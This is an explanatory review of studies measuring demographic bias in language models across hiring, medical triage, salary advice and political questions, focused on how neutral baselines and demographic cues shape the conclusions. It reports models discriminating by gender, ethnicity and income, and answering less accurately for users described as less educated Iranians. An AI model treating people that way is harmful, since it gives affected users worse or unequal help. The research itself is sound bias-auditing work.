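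### Hobbies and languages on Singapore résumés

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether cues like these affect hiring decisions. They had a model write 100 neutral résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, and made 40 variants of each by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The added details suggested that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman, while the work experience and qualifications stayed the same. For example, one fictional Chinese man spoke Mandarin, led a robotics club and built his own computers, and one fictional Malay woman performed Malay dance at weddings.

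Eighteen models judged all 4,100 résumés. When Tan and colleagues asked models to guess applicants' ethnicity and gender, the models' F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The F1 score rewards both finding the members of a group and not mislabelling others, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash's scores depended on what the résumé included.

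| Details in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that languages reveal ethnicity, while activities and hobbies reveal gender. The table supports the claim about gender better than the one about ethnicity. Every row with any cues includes languages, so the other details might have revealed ethnicity just as well by themselves.

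Removing the languages from a résumé is not enough to hide an applicant's ethnicity. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open models on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Only the applicants' community work, activities and interests could suggest that they were Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. The models identified the intended background 75.7 per cent of the time. They were always right with the most explicit cues, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69 per cent across models.

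In Singapore, the cues also affected the models' decisions. In one test, each model compared a résumé with the extra section to the same résumé without it, and could declare a tie. Across all the models, résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked highest and those suggesting Indian applicants ranked lowest. In another test, the models scored each résumé on its own, from 1 to 100. Chinese men again had the highest average score, Malay women had the lowest, and men scored higher than women in all four ethnic groups.

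However, having the extra section seems to have helped an applicant more than belonging to the favoured group did. With ties counted as half a win, every ethnic group beat the neutral résumé on average, winning 56 to 65 per cent of comparisons depending on the group and the type of job. The gap between the most and least successful groups was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Robotics clubs might just sound more useful than dancing, so Tan and colleagues also tested four models on résumés that added only a list of languages. The Chinese version won most often with all four models. Its lead over the least successful version ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a model might still reasonably treat Mandarin as a useful skill because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese.

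Chen and Xiao found no comparable effect in Sydney. The models' scores for minority applicants differed from those for Anglo applicants by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so a model that can identify someone's background doesn't necessarily use it. The two studies differ in their models, jobs and cues, so it's hard to say why their results disagree. The results may also differ because Tan and colleagues counted how often each group tied for the top score, and an applicant can drop out of that tie by losing a single point.

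### Characteristics instead of labels

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested whether characteristics alone can produce stereotyped answers. They adapted short scenes with questions that the text doesn't answer, such as which of two people has trouble remembering things, so the correct response is to abstain. The original version of this scene describes an old man and a younger person. The new version describes Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin.

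The researchers began with 140 characteristics and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people largely agreed. None of the racial cues, including blue eyes, were among the 60, so the test doesn't cover race. Texts may still contain racial cues, such as the word "reddened", that few people would have thought to list.

Eight open models abstained correctly 87 per cent of the time when the scene stated the groups, but only 27 per cent when it gave characteristics instead. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotyping, their average bias rose from 0.05 to 0.31. With placebo details such as "Person A has a blue pen", they abstained at least 93 per cent of the time, so the characteristics must have caused the change. Bias was lowest for gender and highest for caste, although Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.38 on gender.

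Three commercial models also abstained less often, but not all of them became more biased. GPT-5 mini's rate of correct abstention fell from 89 to 42 per cent, while its bias score went from 0.12 to 0.09. It guessed much more often, but its guesses didn't consistently follow the stereotypes.

The open models seem to be less cautious when a text only hints at gender or race than when a label states it. A text with names and pronouns removed could therefore get a more stereotyped answer than either labelled version. The mixture formula can't account for this.

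### Checking a neutral text

The most obvious check is to ask people to guess the person's gender, as Tan and colleagues did with 32 volunteers. Before seeing the extra section, the volunteers answered "cannot determine" 78 per cent of the time, and their F1 score for gender was 0.42. With all the details, the score was 0.96. This check finds cues that people recognise but can miss faint patterns spread over many words. The result also depends on who is guessing. Most of the volunteers worked in Singapore's public sector, and readers elsewhere might not know what a kompang ensemble is.

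Models may recognise more cues, but they will also guess when there are none. Comparing their guesses about texts that came from real men and real women can show whether cues remain. Suppose a model guesses "male" for 90 per cent of the neutral texts based on men's biographies and 70 per cent of those based on women's. Apart from chance error, the 20-point difference must come from residual cues. If it guesses "male" for 80 per cent of both, its guesses lean towards men but show no sign of residual cues. This comparison isn't possible with invented applicants, because they have no true gender. Direct questions can also prompt guesses that a model wouldn't otherwise make, and Tan and colleagues told their models to guess from stereotypes.

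A classifier trained to predict the original gender or race from the neutral texts can find patterns that readers would miss. It needs many texts whose original gender or race is known, and it must be tested on people whose texts it hasn't seen. If it does no better than chance, the texts may still not be neutral, because a classifier that only counts words will miss cues that depend on context. If it does better than chance, the texts still contain clues to gender or race, but a language model may not use them.

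Researchers can also check a sample of texts for words that still reveal gender or race. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose salaries based on a short biography and a photograph, and edited only the face to vary race and gender. They had GPT-5.2 check the model-written biographies of chief executives and cooks and quote any words that identified a demographic group. It flagged about five biographies out of 100.

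A leak of that size would have little effect by itself. If 5 per cent of the texts revealed the person's gender and the rest revealed nothing, the leak could shift the neutral average by at most 5 per cent of the gap between the male and female answers, or 30 cents in the hourly-rate example. But searching for quotable words can't detect a pattern spread across a whole text. Chen and colleagues also report results only for the generated biographies, not for those of doctors, nurses, teachers and lawyers, which came from the *Bias in Bios* collection, where De-Arteaga and colleagues had found residual cues.

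### The cost of removing more cues

Deleting more words from a text that still reveals gender or race also removes useful information. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested this on 709,000 résumés from IT firms. Deleting the words that predicted gender removed much of the gender information, but beyond a certain point, a program that screened the résumés performed worse.

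Tan and colleagues left the extra section out of their neutral résumés because almost any language or hobby suggests something about a person, but this made those résumés shorter and less complete than the others. Chen and Xiao tried filling the section with text that suggested no particular background. When models had to choose between a résumé with this filler and one with no extra section, they chose the filler 64.8 per cent of the time. They chose résumés with ethnic cues over the one with no section 58.8 to 63.4 per cent of the time. Every group therefore appears to have an advantage over the résumé with no section, but a slight disadvantage relative to the one with filler. Most of the models called nearly every pair a tie when they were allowed to, so these preferences were weak, but the choice of neutral version can still change whether a group appears to be favoured or disfavoured.

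A bare prompt about "the applicant" can show what a model assumes when it has little to go on, but that assumption may hardly matter for a two-page résumé full of other cues. For studying how a model treats realistic applications, a better approach is to keep the cues that remain and balance them. A researcher can take equal numbers of résumés from men and women in the same jobs, then make a male, a female and a neutral version of each.

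## What has the neutral version shown in studies of hiring, medicine and advice?

Suppose a model offers Daniel $310,000 and Laura $295,000. The neutral version can help show whether the model is lowering Laura's offer or raising Daniel's, which the gap alone doesn't reveal. If the model offers "the applicant" $309,000, most of the gap looks like a penalty for women. If it offers $296,000, most of the gap looks like a bonus for men. An employer who hid names would pay women more in the first case and men less in the second.

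### When is a penalty really a penalty?

This reading is safe only if the mention effect is small. In the hourly-rate example, the average offers were $100 for Daniel, $94 for Laura and $99 for the applicant of unstated gender, which looks like a $1 bonus for Daniel and a $5 penalty for Laura. But if stating any gender lowers the offer by $2, Daniel and Laura should be compared with $97 instead, which makes the bonus and the penalty $3 each. The $6 gap between Daniel and Laura is the same either way, because both prompts state a gender.

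Even without a mention effect, a penalty can be hard to tell from a default. Laura's penalty is 5/6 of the gap, and the mixture formula also gives 5/6 as the share of cases in which the model assumes a man, because both are calculated as (N − F) / (M − F). The same result could therefore come from a model that assumes most applicants are men, or from one that assumes nothing but offers women less than applicants whose gender is not stated.

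A neutral version gives much stronger evidence that a label changes the answer ("this label lowers the offer by $5") than that the model assumes a gender or race when none is stated. The direction of the changes is a useful first check. If "man" raises the answer and "woman" lowers it, a mention effect can't fully explain the changes, but if both raise it, a mention effect is a serious possibility.

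### Emergency patients with and without a label

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with an age, symptoms, a history and vital signs. The neutral control version called the person only a "patient". The other versions each added one of 23 labels, such as Black, unhoused, high-income or bisexual. Two physicians checked 200 of the cases, partly to make sure they contained no other demographic details. The models answered four questions about each version: how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

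The final, larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, used 1,000 cases in 32 versions, including the unlabelled control, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) summarises the main differences from the control. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often limited low- and middle-income patients to basic tests or none.

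In the scan results from the 2024 version, the high-income label raised the level of testing above the control and the low-income label lowered it. Without the neutral version, comparing rich and poor patients would have revealed a gap but not which group was getting unusual treatment. If mentioning income at all had the same effect under both labels, that effect could not have moved testing in opposite directions, although it could have made one change look larger than the other.

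The mental health result needs careful interpretation because most of the large changes went the same way. Omar and colleagues list five cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended an assessment for some labelled patients but not for the control. In four of the five, including that of a 45-year-old who hurt their back lifting a heavy box, the labels that triggered the recommendation included "heterosexual". Mentioning a patient's sexuality in a note about a back injury may suggest that somebody thought it was relevant.

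These examples show that simply mentioning a patient's sexuality can have an effect, but this doesn't explain the overall pattern. Omar and colleagues report that, across all the cases, the models recommended assessments about 32 per cent more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for either heterosexual patients or the control. If mentioning sexuality were enough, the heterosexual label would have had much the same effect as the others.

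The size of the gap also varied by question. For each model, Omar and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between the labelled groups and the control. These averages ranged from 2.2 to 25.0 per cent for mental health, but never exceeded 2.4 per cent for the other three questions. Chance variation inflates averages like these, and they did not repeat their prompts to measure it, so some of the smallest figures may be mostly noise. The averages also combine increases with decreases. For example, one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, recommended mental health assessments less often for Arab and Asian patients than for the control.

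A model's neutral answer can be wrong, so the *Nature Medicine* study also compared the models' answers with a baseline from physicians. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. If a model already recommends needless assessments for unlabelled patients, comparing labelled patients only with unlabelled ones will miss that part of the error.

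Newer models have not always done better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases with 32 labels and an unlabelled control. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whatever the patient's symptoms, compared with 41 to 73 per cent for similar groups with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

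These studies provide good evidence about differences in how models treat patients with and without a label, but much weaker evidence about what the models assume. A model might treat an unlabelled patient like a housed one because it assumes the patient has a home, but almost any doctor would do the same. Being unhoused is also medically relevant, since it affects whether a patient can rest, store medicine or return for a check-up.

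### Why did a study of dizziness find the opposite?

The same label can move answers in different directions. For *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 emergency cases involving dizziness, each with a neutral version and 33 versions that carried different labels. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, giving 2.04 million answers.

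In this study, the largest differences from the neutral version were decreases. When the diagnosis was unclear, the models recommended mental health referrals 7.7 percentage points less often for unhoused patients than for the neutral version, 9.1 points less often for unhoused Black patients, and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. In the earlier study, patients labelled unhoused or transgender had received more mental health recommendations than the control. The result for low-income patients also differed, with models recommending brain scans 4.0 points more often than for the neutral version.

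Anxiety is a common explanation for dizziness, so the models may have recommended many mental health referrals for unlabelled patients and fewer when a label suggested another cause. That would fit the results, but the studies also used different models, cases and questions, which could also explain the difference. Neither study is enough to conclude that models generally refer unhoused patients for more, or less, mental health care.

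Tessler and colleagues' figures also show why a neutral version works best alongside several related labels. Compared with the neutral version, "Black and unhoused" lowered referrals by 9.1 points, while "unhoused" alone lowered them by 7.7 points. The 1.4-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, as each 95 per cent interval is nearly 4 points wide. Without the result for "unhoused" alone, the full 9.1-point drop could be mistaken for an effect of race.

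The departures shrank when the cases included clearer diagnostic information. This is somewhat reassuring for doctors who give a model full notes, and it means results from short, ambiguous cases may overstate the effect of a label elsewhere. As with the emergency cases, the neutral version supports a claim about differences. To support a claim about a default race, a researcher would have to show that one racial label left the answers almost unchanged while the others changed them clearly more than a placebo did.

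### Taking gender out of patients' stories

Omar and Tessler started with an unlabelled case and added labels, whereas Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They took 50 summaries of cancer patients with their questions, and 50 health questions from Reddit, and had a small model, Llama 3 8B, write one version of each with the gender swapped and another with gender markers removed. They had already excluded cases that mentioned pregnancy, menstruation or sex-specific conditions, which would have been obvious clues to gender even after the markers were removed.

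Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as a lab test or a specialist. No student saw two versions of the same case. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that changing or removing the patient's gender affected the models more than the students, as did changing the writing style.

That conclusion depends on a measure that may not suit the data. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original version predicts the answer to the edited one, and a higher score counts as greater stability. But the score can't exceed the amount of variation in the answers. Suppose a model tells 2 per cent of patients to manage at home, and gives every patient the same answer in both versions. It is perfectly stable but scores only 0.14 bits, while students who recommend managing at home for 40 per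 cent of patients could score up to 0.97 bits.

The real figures were close to those in this example. The models hardly ever recommended managing at home, while the students did so about 37 percentage points more often. The models also recommended extra resources for nearly everyone. At least some of the students' apparent stability could therefore come from giving more varied answers. The students tended to agree with each other less than the models did, so it is rather surprising that their answers were more consistent across versions read by different students.

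Counting how often each answer changed would avoid this problem, but the count would still need to be compared with the count for a simple paraphrase. Removing gender may have no more effect than ordinary rewording, as Yang and colleagues found with their 100 patient descriptions. The study therefore supports only a weak claim about differences and doesn't show what models assume.

The dataset could support a better test of whether a model assumes a gender, because it records each patient's original gender. If a model assumes that patients are men, removing gender from a man's case should change its answers little, while removing it from a woman's case should change them about as much as rewriting her as a man. If both removals have the same effect, the cause is more likely to be the rewording or the lack of any mention of gender than a male default. With 100 original cases, the test could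 detect only a large default.

### Choosing between two candidates

In hiring studies, researchers often ask a model to choose between two people, which makes it harder to tell whether the model favours one or penalises the other. Rozado found that models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, which could mean that a woman's name helps, that a man's name hurts, or both.

These models' preference for women is well established. Rozado showed them each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time so that differences in quality cancelled out. All 22 models chose women more often than men. The models together also chose women more often in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of choices that went to women to 58.9 per cent.

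The version with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" hid both candidates' genders at once. Once Rozado alternated the letters, the two hidden genders had the same CVs and letters equally often, so an even split between men and women was almost guaranteed. The result confirms that the names caused the original preference, but it can't show which group the model treated unusually. It also can't show whether the model assumes a gender by default, since a model that assumed both candidates were men would produce the same even split.

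A mixed contest would be more informative. A researcher could have Laura, then Daniel, compete against the same unnamed candidate. The table shows three possible results if women beat men 57 per cent of the time.

| Laura against unnamed | Daniel against unnamed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 57% | Wins 50% | Bonus for women |
| Wins 50% | Wins 43% | Penalty for men |
| Wins 60% | Wins 53% | Mention effect, plus a preference for women |

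The third result is a realistic possibility. In the Singapore résumé study, résumés with ethnic cues tended to do better than the version without them, whichever ethnic group the cues suggested. In Rozado's experiment, adding pronouns also helped both men and women. The overall advantage of having pronouns was 3 points, a little under half the 6.9-point advantage of being a woman. The pronouns may have suggested something about the candidate besides gender, such as an attitude to social issues. If mentioning a group has an effect of that size, it could easily make a penalty against the group look like a bonus when compared with the neutral version.

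The order of the candidates had a larger effect than gender did. When Rozado re-examined the results for CVs with names, he found that the models chose the first candidate listed 63.5 per cent of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 models significantly favoured the first candidate, and the other favoured the second. Each gender came first equally often, so this doesn't explain the preference for women. But if a study always listed the unnamed candidate first, a model that ignored names could still appear to prefer unnamed candidates by 63.5 to 36.5.

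Scoring CVs one at a time avoids order effects and lets one group's score change without changing the other's. When Rozado had models rate single CVs from 1 to 10, those with female names scored negligibly higher, and the difference was not significant for any individual model. He did not include nameless copies, which could have shown which group's scores differed from the nameless version, though detecting such a small difference would have required a great many ratings.

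### Do models favour women in every decision?

Rozado (2026) extended the method beyond hiring in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Twenty models made choices in 12 situations where being chosen is good, such as receiving a mortgage, and 12 where it is bad, such as being evicted. In the good situations, they chose women 56.4 per cent of the time when the prompt included both a gendered name and a line stating the gender, and 54.1 per cent of the time when it included only the name.

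In the bad situations, the models chose men 51.3 per cent of the time, so the preference for women cannot be explained simply by the models naming women more often whatever the question. The only bad situation with a significant difference was a relationship dispute, where the models blamed the man more often. The preference for women was not significant in the two medical situations, an organ transplant and priority for treatment.

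The models showed very little preference by race. White candidates did slightly worse in the good situations when the prompt stated everyone's race, but this difference disappeared when only names indicated it. The order of the candidates again mattered more, and the first candidate got 57.2 per cent of the good outcomes in the gender experiment. The effect of order was much weaker or absent in the bad situations.

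None of these prompts was neutral, because they all kept the names. Removing the line that stated gender weakened the cue and reduced the preference by 2.3 points, but we can't extrapolate from this to a prompt with no cue. Both of Rozado's studies therefore support claims about differences in how the models treat men and women, but don't show what the models assume about a candidate of unknown gender.

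### Is "a human" the same as "a person"?

Researchers who study advice often describe the user, or tell the model to adopt an identity, and compare the answers with those to a prompt without a description. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, added two more baselines. In one experiment, they told models "You are a female" or "You are a male" before a multiple-choice test of 1,800 questions on 18 subjects. They also tried "You are a human", "You are a person" and no identity. Averaging their results over the subjects gives these scores:

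| Identity | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| Human | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| Person | 66.6% | 70.3% |
| Female | 66.8% | 70.2% |
| Male | 66.8% | 69.8% |

Claude answered 17 more questions correctly out of 1,800 as a "human" than as a "person", while its scores as "female" and "male" differed by one question. GPT-4o mini instead did better as a "person" than as a "human". The researchers asked each question only once per identity, so these small differences are probably noise. But someone who had used only one neutral wording could have concluded that Claude does slightly better, or slightly worse, when given a gender.

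Since the male and female scores are almost equal, the test also can't reveal a default, however many baselines it includes.

Sorokovikova and colleagues did find a gap in salary advice. They had four models suggest an opening salary for a job interview in Denver, 30 times for each combination of identity, field and seniority. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men. More than a quarter of the comparisons between two identities in the same category, such as two ethnic groups, were significant. The experiment included a version without an identity, but not "I am a person" or "I am a human". Those baselines would have been most useful here, because they would have shown whether women's figures fall below those for someone who states an uninformative identity. The results are good evidence that the models advise men and women differently, but they don't show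 which identity the models assume when the user states none.

### "No biography" and "a neutral biography"

A prompt without a description can be a particularly poor baseline when the labelled prompts contain several sentences about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before test questions and used the question alone as the control. In one experiment, the biographies differed in the user's country and education but were otherwise very similar. The table shows how many science questions two of the models answered correctly.

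| Biography | Llama 3 8B | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 67.4% | 94.1% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.0% | 94.8% |
| American, less educated | 74.3% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Both models were more than 20 points less accurate for less educated Iranians than in the control (first and last rows). Claude's drop largely reflects a penalty for these users, because its accuracy for highly educated users was close to the control. Llama's accuracy also fell by 21 points for a highly educated American, so most of its drop came from having a biography like these at all.

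The effect of a biography also varied within one model, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. On questions about common misconceptions, the same four biographies raised Llama's accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points. In another experiment, which used six biographies based on those of real doctoral students, Llama's accuracy on the science questions was slightly above the control with all six.

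The problem also affects estimates of a default gender. In two of the experiments, Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed the user's gender by changing only the name. Claude got 78.2 per cent of the questions about misconceptions right with no biography. Averaged over American, Iranian and Chinese users, its accuracy was:

| Users | Men | Women | Estimated share assumed male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | 79.5% | 77.4% | 0.37 |
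| Less educated | 74.7% | 72.9% | 3.0 |

The last column applies the mixture formula to these averages, using the question alone as the neutral version. The first estimate would mean that Claude usually assumes a woman, and the second is impossible. Both rows use the same control, so the first estimate is no more trustworthy than the second, even though it looks reasonable.

A neutral biography would leave out only the detail being tested, such as the user's name or education, and keep the others, such as country and interests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues can compare users with different biographies fairly well, but their control can't show what a model assumes about someone who hasn't described themselves.

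### Baselines for political advice

A prompt without a biography can still be informative when labels have strong effects in opposite directions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from national election surveys, with and without a biography of the user. They wrote 2,700 biographies by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education. One describes a liberal Black man in his forties who finished secondary school.

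In every model they analysed, "liberal" and "conservative" moved the answers in opposite directions from the no-biography baseline. The gap between the two ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, and it appeared in recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Adding a biography can't by itself explain shifts in opposite directions, but it could have moved both sets of answers by the same amount. The baseline's position between them is therefore weak evidence of which ideology a model assumes.

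Biographies can also affect whether a model answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9 per cent of the prompts with biographies. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often for conservative users. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this analysis because keeping only its usable answers would have meant comparing the baseline with an unusual selection of prompts. For the other models, the result held when the researchers compared only questions that the models had answered for users of different ideologies.

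Gender and race had much smaller effects than ideology. Each attribute was scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the variation in answers it explained. Ideology scored between 0.10 and 0.37, and no other attribute scored above 0.02. This is evidence that stating a user's gender hardly changes these models' political answers. Because the answers differ so little by gender, the questions are poorly suited to finding a default gender.

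## Does it matter whether gender or race is stated or only signalled?

Most studies of hiring, medicine and advice use a single cue, such as a name or a label, to convey a person's gender or race. A finding about "women" or "Black users" applies beyond that cue only if other cues would produce similar results.

### One question in five forms

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues compared several cues on the same questions. The table shows one question without a cue and with four cues that suggest the user is Black.

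| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No cue | A user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor |
| Label | The same question, after a line of stored memory describing the user as a Black male |
| Name | The same question, after a line of stored memory giving the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The same question in African American English, beginning "I done had unexplained weight loss" |
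| Earlier conversation | The same question, after a Black man's chat with a model about converting a Cadillac to electric power |

Researchers have usually picked one of these cues and treated the result as a fact about the group, a practice that goes back to the name-based résumé experiments. With language models, a label is convenient because it fits any prompt and leaves the rest unchanged. Names are easy to take from public records, and real conversations are realistic but expensive to collect. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* draws on a review of 47 papers, some of which used labels such as "Asian woman" while others used names such as "Ms. Huang", with no clear guidelines for choosing between them.

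Treating the cues as interchangeable makes sense if a model first infers the user's group and then bases its answer on that group, because any cue that revealed the group would have the same effect.

### Comparing the cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. They started with 501 questions, then varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to make 4,440 questions about healthcare, 5,000 about salaries and 5,000 about the law. Each question had a yes-or-no answer or a dollar figure as its answer, and the right answer did not depend on race or gender. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, which are all now behind the leading models.

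For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. If the average answer to a salary question was $90,000 with no cue and $91,000 with Black names, the shift was $1,000. They then correlated the shifts from two cues across all questions in a task. A correlation near 1 means the two cues raised and lowered answers to the same questions.

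The correlation between Black and White versions of the same cue was 0.98. It was only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue that signalled the same race, and about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Results for gender were similar, although that comparison did not include dialect. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals race affects these models more than which race it signals.

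### How much of the similarity comes from the shared baseline?

As explained earlier, a shared baseline alone can produce a correlation of 0.5, but that figure assumes that every average rests on the same number of answers. Here, the two open models answered each no-cue question three times, while their average for Black names pooled 300 answers, three for each of 100 names. GPT-5.2 answered each prompt once, so its ratio was also 1 to 100.

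If the cues had no effect at all, and individual answers varied equally in every condition, the expected correlation would be

1 / √((1 + b/x)(1 + b/y))

where b is the number of no-cue answers per question, and x and y are the numbers of answers with each cue. For Black and White names, b is 3 and x and y are both 300, which gives 0.99. The table compares this prediction with the reported figures. The predictions for labels use the 11 labels that mention a Black user and the 8 that mention a White one.

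| Cues compared | Reported correlation | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black names and White names | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Black labels and White labels | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Names and labels for the same race | 0.84 | About 0.95 |
| Dialect and other cues for Black users | 0.49 | About 0.7 |

The first two rows are therefore very weak evidence that the models treat Black and White users alike. Chance alone predicts nearly the same correlations, including the lower one for labels, which Tonneau and colleagues interpret as a sign that labels make the models distinguish more between the races. But chance may not be the cause. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, there is little chance error to share, and the high correlations reflect real shifts.

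The researchers' checks don't settle this. They recalculated similar correlations separately for each run and found them stable, but each calculation still subtracted one shared set of no-cue answers. They also tried other measures of similarity, which a shared error would inflate in much the same way. A better check would use no-cue answers from one run for the Black versions and from another run for the White versions. For the open models, this would require no new data.

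The evidence that different cues have different effects is stronger, because the last two correlations are lower than chance error alone would produce. A smaller test of GPT-5.2 also supports it. The average suggested salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across seven sources of cues and the version with no cue. Repeating the prompts changed these averages far less.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. These figures are compatible with the lower ones because the paper correlates the answers themselves, without subtracting a baseline. Almost anyone who asks a model about chest pain will get advice to see a doctor, so answers to the same questions agree closely even if the cues shift them differently.

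### Can a different cue reverse the gap?

Tonneau and colleagues measured racial bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. This ratio doesn't subtract the no-cue answers, so for most cues the shared baseline can't distort it. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for instance, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users. Gender gaps also reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations.

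The researchers then found that a study using a single cue would get a different direction from the one most cues gave 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations differed from the majority most often, while names rarely did. The majority may be wrong, so a different result is not necessarily an error. With so many prompts, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. OLMo 2 had the largest dialect gaps, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 for the three tasks.

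The dialect ratios also include any effect of rewriting the question, because Tonneau and colleagues had no White dialect to compare with African American English and used the no-cue questions as the White version. They defend this choice by noting that Llama and OLMo 2 guessed "White" for nearly every no-cue question. But they had told the models to make a best guess even when the signals were weak, and GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Unknown".

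Weeber and colleagues found the same instability with six cues, seven models and more than 10 million answers. They tested for differences by gender, race and age on each of eight tasks, which gave 24 comparisons per cue. Names in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) produced a significant difference in one comparison, real conversations in nine, and labels in the user's message in 20. When models judged personal disputes or wrote about political issues, labels reversed the Black–White difference that conversations often produced.

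In their gender results, users who stated that they were non-binary often got different answers from men or women. Unisex names, the closest equivalent among names, produced no such differences. But a unisex name does not tell the model that someone is non-binary, so the two cues describe different groups.

A cue can move answers far from the no-cue version without creating a large gap between groups. Model-written conversations and names in the user's message moved answers furthest, but labels produced the most differences between groups. On the personal disputes, every cue lowered accuracy, by up to seven percentage points. This looks like a mention effect or a response to extra text.

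### Why do cues for the same group differ?

Tonneau and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that some cues signal race much more strongly than others. When asked to guess the user's race, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 99 per cent of the time if a label identified the user as Black. With dialect as the cue, Llama gave that answer 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7 per cent. With names, the rate ranged from 4.7 to 35.6 per cent, depending on the model and the list of names, and with earlier conversations it stayed below 2 per cent. If a study finds no gap with names, then, the model may treat the groups equally, or it may not have inferred race from the names.

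The other explanation is that cues convey more than race. An earlier conversation adds length, a topic and a tone, and raises the prompt's reading level by about five school grades. Dialect lowers it by a little over half a grade. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, while the model's guess about race predicted them in seven. This is only a correlation, and reading level may stand in for other differences between the cues. OLMo 2 is a clearer example because it never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models' answers. The wording itself may have changed the answers, without any assumption about race.

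Names have the same problem. The lists that Tonneau and colleagues used contain the names most strongly associated with each race, and the White men's lists include Yitzchok and Shlomo, which also suggest a religion. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to write profiles of people with names associated with White Americans. It made 80 per cent of them Jewish, significantly different from the share when the prompt stated that the person was White. Someone comparing these names with Black names would be comparing religions as well as races.

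### Opposite responses to stated and signalled race

The best-known evidence that it matters whether race is stated or only signalled is in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard English and measured which adjectives the models linked to the writers. In one set, the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly with negative words, such as "lazy". When the prompt named African Americans, the two models' strongest associations were with positive words, such as "brilliant".

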